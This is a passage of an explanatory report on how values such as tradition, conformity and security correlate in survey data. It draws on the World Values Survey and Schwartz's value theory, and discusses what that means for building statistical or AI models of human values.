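# Modelling correlations among values when learning values from many people's judgements

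## What does it mean for values to be coupled in data from many people?

Social scientists use "values" to mean broad goals, such as security, tradition or personal success, that guide people's choices and that people rank differently. How much a person cares about one value is related to how much they care about others. For example, a person who prizes tradition tends to prize conformity too, and to care less for stimulation. Anyone who fits a statistical model of human values to data from many people has to choose whether to build these relationships into the model or treat each value separately.

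A value dimension is a scale, such as security, on which a model scores a person or a group. Value dimensions are coupled if there is any statistical dependence between them, so that someone's score on one helps predict their score on another. An independent-factor model estimates or predicts each dimension without using the others.

### From answers to a model

The modeller fits one model to pooled judgements from many people, which may be answers, ratings or choices. For example, an interviewer may ask how important religion is in someone's life, raters may mark how good or bad an act seems to them, or people may choose between two outcomes in a moral dilemma.

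The modeller estimates a number for each value from these records, most simply by taking an average. The Human Values Scale is a short questionnaire on ten values, with six possible answers ranging from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". According to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, a person's score on a value is the mean of that value's items. The conformity score uses items 7 and 16 and the tradition score uses items 9 and 20, so answers about tradition don't affect the conformity score.

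Choices need more machinery, because nobody who picks an outcome states a score. A common approach describes each option by how far it serves each value (x₁ for security, x₂ for tradition, and so on) and supposes that a person's liking for the option is a weighted sum:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The probability that the person picks option a over option b rises with U(a) − U(b), usually along an S-shaped logistic curve. Fitting searches for the weights that make the recorded picks most probable, so the result is again one number per value. With those numbers, the model can predict how a new person would answer, how a group's answers would be distributed, or which of two options people would prefer.

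### The World Values Survey and the two schemes most used with it

Much of the evidence on how values correlate comes from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has run national surveys since 1981. Its seventh wave (2017 to 2022) reached 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Studies that used an earlier release report about 94,000 people in 64. Most countries interviewed respondents in person, but Japan and New Zealand surveyed them by post and Canada surveyed them online. According to the World Values Survey, an eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run to 2026.

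The wave 7 master questionnaire of the World Values Survey uses several question formats. Respondents rate the importance of family, friends, leisure time, politics, work and religion on a four-point scale. They also get a list of eleven qualities that children might learn at home, such as good manners and obedience, and may name up to five. This cap matters for studying coupling because it makes the eleven answers depend on one another, whatever the respondents' values are. A respondent who has already named five qualities cannot name a sixth, however much they care about it.

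Researchers usually reduce such answers to a smaller set of scales. Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, name two schemes as dominant. One comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 proposed ten basic values that he expected to find in every society: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). He placed them on a circle, on the theory that neighbouring values serve compatible motives and values far apart tend to conflict. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values. They split security, for instance, into personal safety and the stability of society. They cite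 a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a questionnaire for the nineteen values on 53,472 people.

In Schwartz's theory, the theorist partly chooses where one value ends and the next begins. In work with colleagues, Schwartz compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours and objects that the studies using the theory had all treated the ten values as discrete. For data on these values, the European Social Survey, which includes a short form of Schwartz's own questionnaire, is a better source than the World Values Survey. Beckers and colleagues point out that the 2005–2006 World Values Survey had only one item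 for each value, and the wave 7 master questionnaire has no section for them.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised how whole societies differ using two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride, strict family norms) to secular-rational values, which give these things less weight. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values such as individual freedom, tolerance of minorities and a say in public decisions. In Inglehart's account, industrialisation moves societies from traditional towards secular-rational values, and the later growth of a post-industrial economy moves them from survival towards self-expression values. Each axis exists only because many separate answers are coupled, rising and falling together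 from country to country. The two axes are uncorrelated because the statistical technique Inglehart and Welzel used requires them to be, so the lack of correlation is not evidence about societies.

The two schemes overlap, but not enough for one to replace the other. Among 762 members of a German online panel, Beckers and colleagues found that people with stronger self-expression values scored higher on universalism and self-direction and lower on security and on tradition and conformity. None of these correlations exceeded 0.4 in size. The panel members were volunteers, so the figures do not describe Germans in general.

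### Marginal and joint distributions

The marginal distribution of a question is the way its answers spread when one ignores every other question. The joint distribution of several questions is the way combinations of answers spread. Suppose that half of a population supports policy A and half supports policy B. Those two marginal figures are compatible with very different populations:

| Share of the population | Always together | Unrelated | Never together |
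|---|---|---|---|
| Supports both A and B | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Supports A only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Supports B only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Supports neither | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Total for A** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Total for B** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

An independent-factor model uses only the two totals. It multiplies them and predicts 25% for every combination, whichever population the data came from. This is exactly right for the unrelated population, but for the population in which support always goes together, it puts half of the people into combinations that nobody holds. The covariance of the two answers distinguishes the three populations. It is the share who support both minus the product of the two totals, and it equals 0.25, 0 and −0.25 from left to right.

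The difference matters when someone offers the two policies as a package. If support for them always goes together, half of the population wants the whole package and the other half wants none of it, whereas if support never goes together, everyone likes exactly one of the two policies. In both populations, a person's view of B can be predicted from their view of A, but an independent-factor model that doesn't use the view of A can do no better than chance.

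The independent-factor model makes no error on the totals, though, so a test that looks only at totals will never penalise it. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), a test for language models built from wave 7, shows how this happens in practice. The survey file has one row per person and one column per question, so it contains the full joint distribution. The researchers split the file into more than 20 million examples, each of which pairs a person's background (country, education and the like) with a single value question and that person's answer. The input does not include the person's other value answers.

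In their case study, Zhao and colleagues then compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of human answers, one question at a time. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Shuffling the model's answers among people of the same background, separately for each question, would remove every coupling within those groups but leave the score unchanged.

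Even so, a model that predicts each value from background alone can reproduce some coupling. If older people score higher on both tradition and conformity, separate predictions of the two from age will rise together. The model leaves out the dependence that remains among people of the same age, country and education. We can't determine the size of that dependence from the marginal distributions.

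### Four things that go by the name of coupling

"Coupled" can refer to at least four different facts, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. The weighted sum from the choice model helps distinguish them.

Two values are usually called coupled when the priorities people give them correlate across a population. People with a high weight w₁ on one value tend to have a high weight w₂ on the other, or a low one. Tradition and conformity are an example. The correlation describes the population and not any single person, who has only one weight for each value. The set of all such correlations is called the individual-level structure of values.

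One can also average each value within a country and correlate the averages across countries. This country-level structure can differ from the individual-level one, even in sign. For example, suppose two countries have two inhabitants each. In the first, one person scores 1 on tradition and 2 on security, and the other scores 2 on tradition and 1 on security. In the second, one person scores 4 on tradition and 5 on security, and the other scores 5 on tradition and 4 on security. Within each country, the person who cares more about tradition cares less about security, so the correlation is −1. But the averages are 1.5 on both values in the first country and 4.5 on both in the second, so the correlation across countries is +1. Pooling all four people gives a correlation of +0.8, despite the negative correlation within each country.

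Real data are less extreme, but the two structures do differ. Schwartz uses ten values to compare persons and seven to compare cultures. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues (2010), in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*, also found an imperfect match, and traced part of it to the small number of countries in the sample and to particular items whose position differs between the levels. Some of the mismatch may therefore be noise, but it is still reason enough not to build a correlation found across countries into a model of persons.

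Values can also be coupled in the options that people judge, independently of any coupling in the people themselves. In this case, x₁ and x₂ go together. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of defying authority, which expresses both self-direction and stimulation and goes against conformity. If every option in a data set that serves self-direction serves stimulation to the same degree, the choices reveal only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Fixing this requires new options in which the two values don't always go together, not more respondents. Schwartz's theory holds that people's priorities come to form a pattern because people keep meeting acts that serve two values together, or serve one and work against the other. A modeller who accepts this hypothesis about where correlated priorities come from still has to distinguish coupling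 in the weights from coupling in the options.

Finally, interaction means that the weight of one value depends on whether another is at stake. A person may want to keep an old custom as long as it endangers no one, and give it no weight once it does. A weighted sum cannot express this without a further term, w₁₂x₁x₂, which affects the total only when both values are present in the option. Unlike a correlation, an interaction can exist within a single person. A population can have many interactions and no correlation among the weights, or the reverse, so the covariance between people's scores on tradition and security does not show whether anyone reasons about the custom this way.

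Someone who wants to put couplings into a learned model first has to know how values are coupled in people and in cultures, and how much of that pattern the questionnaires themselves produce. They then have to represent the pattern so that a model can estimate it from a limited number of answers. They also have to ask whether including couplings is worthwhile, because couplings are hard to learn. Ten value dimensions have ten averages but 45 pairs, and nineteen dimensions have 171 pairs.

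## How are people's values correlated, and how much of that is measurement?

Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle by compatibility, from self-direction round to universalism, which lies next to self-direction. Stimulation and hedonism are neighbours because a person who takes up a new sport, for example, may get both novelty and pleasure from it. Security lies far from stimulation because novelty often makes people's lives less stable. If people's priorities follow these compatibilities, the correlation between two values should fall with every step that separates them and be lowest for values directly opposite each other.

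Schwartz also sorts the ten values into four broad groups. Openness to change contains self-direction and stimulation; self-enhancement contains achievement and power; conservation contains security, conformity and tradition; and self-transcendence contains benevolence and universalism. Hedonism lies on the border between openness and self-enhancement, and researchers often count it with openness. Conservation is opposite openness on the circle, and self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement.

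The prediction is about the order of the correlations, not their sign. Neighbouring values can correlate negatively, as long as values further apart correlate more negatively. In *Relations between values vary with economic development*, Rudnev calls it a common misconception that values close together on the circle must correlate positively.

### How researchers tested the circle

In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz concluded that two dimensions of conflict organise people's values. His evidence came from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries who answered a 56-item questionnaire, according to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025).

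Most tests of the circle use multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of the correlations between every pair of items into a map. A program places each item as a point on a flat surface, so that the more highly two items correlate, the closer together they lie. In the common version, only the order of the distances has to match the order of the correlations. Suppose that stimulation correlates at 0.4 with hedonism and at −0.3 with security, and that hedonism correlates at −0.1 with security. The shortest distance on the map must then be between stimulation and hedonism, and the longest between stimulation and security.

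Three points can always be arranged on a flat surface so that their distances follow the required order, but 56 points usually can't. The program therefore starts from some arrangement, measures how far the distances depart from that order, moves the points slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats until no small move reduces it further. The researcher then tries to draw boundaries on the map that put all the items for each value into one wedge. If the wedges appear in the predicted order, the researcher counts the map as support for the circle.

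That last step relies on the researcher's visual judgement. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, object that the step lacks objective criteria, and they cite earlier work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased towards circular maps. The map also doesn't show whether correlations are positive or negative, because it depends only on their order. If every correlation rose by 0.3, the map would stay the same.

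Schwartz and Boehnke (2004) describe *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis* as the first statistical test of the theory. They fixed the correlations among the values to a pattern a circle would produce and measured how far the observed correlations departed from it. But, as Steinmetz and colleagues point out, they pooled 46 samples, so they did not examine whether the circle fitted some cultures better than others.

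Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people, and sorted them into eight clusters of similar tables. To each cluster they fitted a curve that gives the correlation between two values as a function of the angle θ between them on the circle. In its simplest form (the full version adds further cosine terms), the curve is:

r(θ) = b₀ + b₁ cos θ

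The constant b₀ raises or lowers all the correlations together, and b₁ sets how steeply they fall from neighbours to opposites. Only three of the eight clusters both fitted well and adequately matched the predicted arrangement. The collection was not a random sample of the research, because only 42 of the studies had printed their correlations, and 60 of the 230 authors whom Steinmetz and colleagues emailed sent theirs.

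Tests using maps have given the theory more support. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The Structural Organization of Human Values*, found the circle in 71 representative national samples from 32 European Social Survey countries, although the fit was worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen-value version on 6,059 people in ten countries and report that the maps "largely" supported the predicted order. They also re-examined older maps, which suggest why they see the circle as a continuum. Within self-direction, items about independent thought lay nearer to universalism, and items about independent action lay nearer to stimulation.

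Some evidence suggests that the circle also holds within individuals. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) cites a study by Gollan and Witte in which the circle fitted the value profiles of more than 70% of European respondents quite well. It fitted less well in southern and eastern Europe.

A recent test, *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), used chat logs instead of a questionnaire. It split 79 logs from 18 people into 5,869 conversations. A language model rated how strongly the person expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, from 1 to 5, or marked that there was no evidence. Koo and colleagues then subtracted each person's average level and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values, 0.09 between values two steps apart, 0.03 at three steps, −0.10 at four and −0.17 between opposites.

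These correlations describe which values people express together in a conversation, not which priorities go together across a population. They fit Schwartz's idea that neighbouring values are relevant on the same occasions. Some rest on little data, because the model found evidence about universalism in only 21% of conversations and about tradition in only 18%. The highest correlation among neighbours, 0.61 between tradition and conformity, comes from that 18%.

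### Correlations between the broad groups in 104 countries

Maps don't show the sign or size of correlations, so Rudnev and colleagues computed the correlations between the four broad groups directly. They combined ten surveys, with 376 samples and 466,047 people in total. They first centred the data by subtracting each person's mean answer from all of that person's answers. They then calculated every correlation within a country, so differences between national averages don't affect the results.

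| Pair of broad groups | Place on the circle | Average correlation | Range across samples | Effect of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 | −0.86 to −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 | −0.76 to −0.26 | −0.01 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the next row) | +0.11 |
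| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the row above) | +0.08 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours | +0.09 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | +0.08 | −0.45 to 0.55 | −0.12 |

The opposing pairs correlate negatively in every sample, but the correlations for neighbouring pairs vary widely. People who prize openness are slightly more likely to prize self-enhancement and clearly less likely to prize self-transcendence, although openness borders both groups. Rudnev and colleagues conclude that the main division in most countries is between a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence) and a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement).

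The strength of this division depends on the country. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, openness and self-enhancement correlated positively in 14 of 29 countries. The correlation was negative in France and, in Rudnev's words, "very positive" in Slovakia.

Part of this variation is associated with national income. The last column of the table gives the standardised effect of income per head (on a logarithmic scale) on each correlation, with average years of schooling held constant. In richer countries, openness conflicts less with self-transcendence, and conservation is less aligned with it. Income alone explained up to 40% of the differences in a correlation between samples, whereas schooling explained at most 13% and income inequality less than 9%. Schooling had the opposite effect to income, which Rudnev and colleagues had not expected. They warn that this may be due to confounding,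 since richer countries also have more schooling.

They explain the income effect through needs. Where people have to worry about survival, few can pursue personal growth, and as a country gets richer, people can achieve a wider range of goals. This pattern may be visible in an earlier study by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, which sorted Europeans into five groups by their value profiles. Four groups, with about 80% of the people, lay along the line from social to personal focus. The other 20% valued both openness and self-transcendence highly, and some less developed countries had nobody in this group. The more such people a country has, the weaker the conflict between openness and self-transcendence in its data.

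This variation can bias the results of a model that includes one value but omits a neighbouring one. Davidov and colleagues found that self-transcendence predicts favourable attitudes to immigrants more strongly in richer countries. Rudnev and colleagues point out that the analysis did not include openness. In poorer countries, people who score high on self-transcendence tend to score low on openness. If openness also makes people more favourable to immigrants, omitting it makes the effect of self-transcendence look smaller than it is in those countries.

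### High answers to everything, and the cost of correcting for them

Some people give high answers whatever the question. Let a person's answer on value i be

xᵢ = vᵢ + a

where vᵢ is the person's priority and a is a habit of giving high answers, which is the same for every value and unrelated to the priorities. Suppose that each priority has a variance of 1 and the habit has a variance of 0.5. Two unrelated values will then correlate at 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Two values with a true correlation of −0.3 will appear to correlate at (−0.3 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.13, so a real conflict looks like a mild affinity.

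Centring removes the habit completely, because a is part of the person's mean and drops out when the researcher subtracts it. But centring also forces each person's scores to add up to zero. If one score is above the person's mean, others must be below it, which creates negative correlations among unrelated values.

We can work out how large they are. Suppose there are k values, each with variance v after centring, and let c be the average covariance between two of them. The scores always add up to zero, so their sum has no variance:

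kv + k(k − 1)c = 0

It follows that c/v = −1/(k − 1). Ten unrelated values of equal variance end up correlated at −1/9, or about −0.11, and four at −1/3. If the values are related, the correlations of individual pairs can be higher or lower, but their average is still −1/(k − 1) if the variances are equal.

The six average correlations in the table have a mean of −0.32, almost exactly the −1/3 that centring four scores would force. The match is not perfect because Rudnev and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the items, and the broad groups contain different numbers of items. Only the differences between the six correlations carry information about people. Centring also constrains the effects of income. The four effects on neighbouring pairs add up to 0.01, but they have to nearly cancel if the correlations of the opposing pairs don't change, so they are not four separate findings.

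The constraint also limits how independent neighbouring groups can be. Rudnev and colleagues describe these groups as more independent in richer countries, where several of the correlations between them are closer to zero. But with the opposing pairs at −0.73 and −0.56, the four neighbouring correlations have to average about −0.18, so they can't all be zero. It is safer to say that these correlations become more alike as income rises, as one would expect if the values formed a rounder circle.

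Leaving the answers uncentred does not solve the problem, because the data contain no measure of a. Someone who cares deeply about everything gives the same answers as someone who ticks high numbers out of habit. To tell them apart, a researcher needs more evidence, such as the same person's answers to unrelated questions or to items worded in opposite directions. Rudnev and colleagues defend centring by arguing that the relative importance of values guides people's attitudes and behaviour. This is a reason to study centred scores, but it does not make a negative correlation between them evidence that the values conflict.

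Random error, by contrast, pulls every correlation towards zero. The World Values Survey data in the study had one item per value, so its scores are noisier than those of the European Social Survey. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement correlate at −0.45 and −0.48 in the two World Values Survey waves, compared with −0.56 or −0.57 in every round of the European Social Survey. Noise probably explains at least part of the gap, although the surveys also cover different countries.

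### Coupling that comes from raters and coders

When one person judges another, an overall impression can affect the ratings on separate scales. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities correlated more highly than seemed plausible. A rater who thinks someone is kind may rate that person higher on benevolence, but also higher on universalism and lower on power, with little evidence for either. Centring cannot remove this kind of halo, because the impression raises some scores and lowers others.

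The ratings that Koo and colleagues took from conversations could have this problem. One language model, told to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, rated all ten values in a single pass. If it had learned from texts about the theory that stimulation and conformity conflict, it might have rated one low because it had rated the other high. As a check, Koo and colleagues asked the participants whether they showed more of a given value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the direction of the model's ratings in 71.2% of cases. This supports the ratings of single values but does not test the correlations between them.

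Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans judge which of the nineteen values 5,211 social media posts expressed. Agreement between raters was low, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. For eight of the values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, raters' own commitment to the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Raters' values can therefore create correlations between pooled labels. If people who prize achievement also tend to prize control over resources, and they see both in the posts they read, the two labels will be correlated even if the posts give no reason for it.

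The rating procedure can also add correlation. To save time, the raters in this study first judged broad values and looked at the narrower ones only if they had marked the broad value as present. Suppose a rater marks a broad value in 30% of posts, and then marks each of two narrower values in half of those posts, independently of each other. Each narrow value appears in 15% of posts, and both appear together in 7.5%. If skipped values count as absent, the two labels correlate at 0.41 across all posts, even though they are independent in the posts where the rater judged them.

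Coupling can also arise after people have answered, when a researcher decides which answers count towards which value. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, wanted to score about 95,000 respondents to wave 7 of the World Values Survey on Schwartz's ten values. The survey does not measure these values directly, so they gave each of 242 survey questions a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for every value. A question can count towards several values, with full weight for each.

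Values that share questions correlate by construction. Suppose two values have n₁ and n₂ questions and share m of them with the same sign. If answers to different questions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two scores will correlate at m/√(n₁n₂). With 24 questions each and 8 in common, the correlation is 0.33, or −0.33 if the shared questions count in opposite directions. The Human Values Scale avoids this problem because each of its items belongs to only one value.

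Such a scoring key can produce some of the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, even if respondents answer at random. For example, a coder who knows the theory is likely to count a question about obedience for conformity and tradition and against self-direction. Zhang and colleagues use the covariances of their scores to compare populations, so the key affects those comparisons too. A researcher studying how values correlate can assign each question to only one value, or leave out the questions that two values share when correlating them.

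### Are moral values separate modules?

Researchers who study moral judgement also disagree about coupling. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, traces moral judgements to several sets of intuitions. The best-known version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some of its proponents describe the foundations as modules, meaning mental mechanisms that evolved to deal with different problems, such as protecting children or avoiding disease. This suggests a model could treat each foundation separately.

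The main evidence that the foundations are distinct comes from factor analysis of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores people on each of the five. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) compared models with different numbers of latent factors, and the comparison favoured five. But these models allow the factors to correlate, so although the result shows that people's answers distinguish loyalty from authority, the two could still be strongly correlated. Scores for loyalty, authority and purity tend to rise together, as do those for care and fairness, and researchers often reduce the five scores to these two groups.

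Critics such as Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that a single perception of harm underlies all moral judgement, which would make the foundations correlate. But separate mechanisms would also produce correlated scores if the same upbringing, religion or party strengthened several of them at once, so the correlations can't show who is right. A modeller doesn't need to settle this, because scores that correlate across people help predict one another either way.

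How strongly values are coupled may depend on who is answering. In *Conservatives' Moral Foundations Are More Densely Connected Than Liberals' Moral Foundations*, Turner-Zwinkels, Johnson and colleagues (2021) compared networks of moral beliefs among liberals and conservatives in the United States and New Zealand. A link in these networks represents direct coupling, which is the dependence between two beliefs that remains when all the other measured beliefs are held fixed. Conservatives' networks were more densely connected. Among liberals, care and fairness were more separate from loyalty, authority and purity.

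Measurement could explain some of this difference. In the standard questionnaire, a higher answer always means more moral concern, so a stronger habit of giving high answers in one group would add links to that group's network. Also, if most liberals give purity a low score, there is little variation in their purity scores to correlate with anything else. If the difference is real, though, a model fitted to both groups together will learn an average structure that describes neither well.

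### Which correlations survive correction

For the four broad groups, the forced average of −1/3 is a better benchmark than zero. The correlation between openness and conservation is below it in all 376 samples, and the weakest is −0.45. The correlation between self-transcendence and self-enhancement is well below it on average, but not in every sample. Openness correlates only slightly positively with self-enhancement, as does conservation with self-transcendence, but these correlations are about 0.4 above the benchmark, which is evidence of a clear affinity within each pair.

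Rudnev and colleagues report a correlation of −0.41 between openness and self-transcendence, and the same figure between conservation and self-enhancement. They call these pairs consistently incongruent, but centring alone could produce most of the −0.41, so neither figure is good evidence of conflict. When they repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations turned positive, even those between opposing groups. The sign of the correlation between two values therefore depends heavily on how the researcher treats the answer scale.

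The order of the correlations was similar with and without centring. Pairs of values that share a social or a personal focus had the highest correlations, followed by the other two neighbouring pairs and then the opposing pairs. This agreement is good evidence for the order, because centring and people's tendency to give high answers to everything distort the correlations in opposite directions.

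The effect of national income on neighbouring pairs also appeared in the uncentred data, with schooling held constant. Noisier surveys in poorer countries would not explain it, because noise would also weaken the correlations between opposing groups, which hardly vary with income when schooling is held constant. Rudnev and colleagues also think it unlikely that the questionnaires work differently in poorer countries, since they found much the same pattern with three different instruments.

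The evidence is less secure for the ten separate values. Three clusters out of eight is modest support for the full circle, and the correlations from chat logs depend on a rater that may have been exposed to the expected pattern beforehand. A modeller can rely most on the opposition between openness and conservation, but how strong to make it depends on whether the model uses raw or centred answers.

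## Do cultures' value systems form coherent clusters?

The correlations that Rudnev and colleagues calculated within countries leave out the differences between national averages. The best-known picture of the structure in those differences is Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, which plots each society by its scores on their two axes and draws boundaries around groups such as Protestant Europe and Latin America. If societies fall into such groups, a modeller could learn one set of values for each group, and a few answers would show which set applies.

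"Cluster" can mean several things. Countries may be spread along gradients, with no gaps between them. They may form regional groupings, in which countries that share a region or a history resemble one another more than their wealth would predict. Or they may belong to bounded types, with few countries in between and many values that change together at the boundary. Only bounded types would let a modeller replace a country's own data with a cluster label.

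### Building the map

Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, started with ten questions that appeared in all four waves of the World Values Survey up to 2001. For each of more than 200 national surveys in 78 societies, they averaged the answers to each question. They then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few latent factors that account for the correlations among many measurements. The first factor captures as much of the variance in the ten averages as one factor can, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. Finally, they rotated the two axes together until each question depended mainly on one of them.

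A question's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Inglehart and Welzel also ran the analysis on the answers of 165,594 individuals in 65 societies.

| Question (answer at the traditional or survival end) | Loading, national averages | Loading, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional versus secular-rational** | | |
| God is very important in one's life | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | 0.88 | 0.61 |
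| Abortion is never justifiable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Strong national pride | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority would be good | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| **Survival versus self-expression** | | |
| Economic and physical security come before self-expression | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Not very happy | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Has not signed a petition and would not | 0.74 | 0.54 |
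| One must be very careful about trusting people | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A squared loading is the share of a question's variance that the factor accounts for. The first factor accounts for 83% of the variance in national averages on the importance of God, while the second accounts for only 21% of the variance in national averages on trust.

The axes also correlate with answers to questions outside these ten. For the traditional axis, Inglehart and Welzel list 24 such questions, with correlations across countries ranging from 0.89 for the importance of religion down to 0.40 for wanting many children, and a median of 0.61. They say five questions about religion would have formed a tighter cluster, but that they deliberately chose a wider range of topics.

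### What the two dimensions explain

The two factors account for 46% and 25% of the variance in the ten national averages, or 71% together. If the ten questions were unrelated, any two factors would account for about 20%, or somewhat more in a small sample. The national averages for different questions are therefore substantially correlated.

The 71% applies to ten questions that Inglehart and Welzel selected partly because they fitted the two dimensions. In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel report that two dimensions accounted for "over half" of the cross-national variance in an earlier analysis of more than twenty variables. The announcement of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) goes much further, claiming that "human belief systems boil down to these two major dimensions".

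The 71% isn't specific to the two named axes either. Rotation moves variance between the factors without changing the total, so any other pair of axes in the same plane explains just as much. One natural alternative has an axis running diagonally across the map. This axis alone would separate rich societies from poor ones, because all the high-income societies lie towards the secular and self-expressive corner and all the low-income ones towards the opposite corner.

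The 71% figure describes only variance between countries, because averaging each country's answers removes every difference between people in the same country. If 15% of the variance in a typical answer lies between countries, the two dimensions account for 71% of that 15%, or about 11% of the variance among all the people surveyed. When Inglehart and Welzel analysed individuals directly, the two dimensions accounted for 26% and 13% of the variance. They attribute the lower loadings to random error in individual answers, which averaging cancels out, but averaging also cancels out real disagreement between people in the same country.

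In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined three international surveys and found that country accounted, on average, for only about a tenth of the variance in individuals' values. Of the values studied, conformity looked most like a shared national norm. *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, a meta-analysis of 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's value dimensions, found that about 80% of the variation lies within countries. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, first compared countries through a survey of IBM employees.

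Even with a share of one tenth, national averages can differ clearly. If two countries are of equal size and the value is normally distributed, their averages lie two thirds of a standard deviation apart. Surveys of a thousand people in each country would practically always rank the averages correctly. Yet a random person from the higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other only 68% of the time.

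People often overlook this overlap when they apply a national score to something within the nation. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), a critique of such inferences, cites the argument that industrial relations in the United States must be aggressive because the country is "masculine" on Hofstede's scale.

### How pooling countries creates a correlation

Two values can correlate strongly in data pooled across countries even if they are unrelated within every country. Suppose two countries have equal samples, and within each country the two values are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the average scores on the two values are (1, 1) in the first country and (−1, −1) in the second, the correlation in the pooled data is 0.5.

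In the pooled data, the overall average of each value is 0. Each value has a variance of 1 from differences within the countries and another 1 from the gap between them, or 2 in total. The covariance within the countries is 0. Between them it is 1, because the two averages are always on the same side of zero, with products of 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1). The pooled correlation is therefore:

r = (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5

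More generally, let ρ be the share of each value's variance that lies between countries, and suppose it is the same for both values. Then:

r(pooled) = (1 − ρ) × r(within) + ρ × r(between)

Here r(within) is the average correlation inside countries, and r(between) is the correlation across national averages. In the example, ρ is 0.5, which is far above what Fischer and Schwartz found for basic values. With a ρ of 0.1, the same two countries would produce a pooled correlation of 0.1. Pooling therefore distorts correlations little for values on which countries differ slightly, and much more for questions on which they differ a lot, such as the importance of God.

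The pooled correlation of 0.5 can still help with prediction. A person's first score is evidence of which country they come from, and this helps predict the second. But if the model already has the country as an input, the first score adds nothing. A modeller who wants the correlation among people from the same country has to subtract each country's averages before calculating it.

The *EVALUESTEER* benchmark (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the map to individuals. It uses the ten questions to sort about 94,000 respondents into four quadrants, to test whether language models that score answers can adapt to a user's values. The two dimensions were correlated among these respondents, although the paper describes the dimensions as orthogonal. Of the respondents, 41.0% were traditional and survival-oriented and 29.0% were secular and self-expressive, while only 17.2% were secular and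 survival-oriented and 12.8% were traditional and self-expressive.

From these figures, 53.8% of respondents were traditional and 58.2% survival-oriented. If the two labels were independent, 49% of people would fall into the mixed quadrants, but only 30% did. The correlation between the labels is 0.39, some of which probably comes from pooling respondents from more than sixty countries. Even so, a model that drew each person's position on the two axes independently would produce far too many mixed profiles.

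### Do regions group by nation?

If national cultures are real units, regions of the same country should resemble one another more than they resemble regions of other countries. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, tested this on World Values Survey data from 299 regions in 28 countries across Asia, Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. They averaged each region's answers to each of 26 value questions and ran a clustering program on the averages, without country labels. The program starts with each region as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups.

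In *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, van Pinxteren (2019) found that 58 of the 64 African regions clustered with the other regions of their country. This is strong evidence that the country matters, but using regions as the units may have contributed to the result. Van Pinxteren points out that if a country has two ethnic groups spread evenly over two provinces, the provinces will have the same averages however much the groups differ. Small, homogeneous Rwanda also contributed twelve regions to the study, while large, diverse Ethiopia contributed five.

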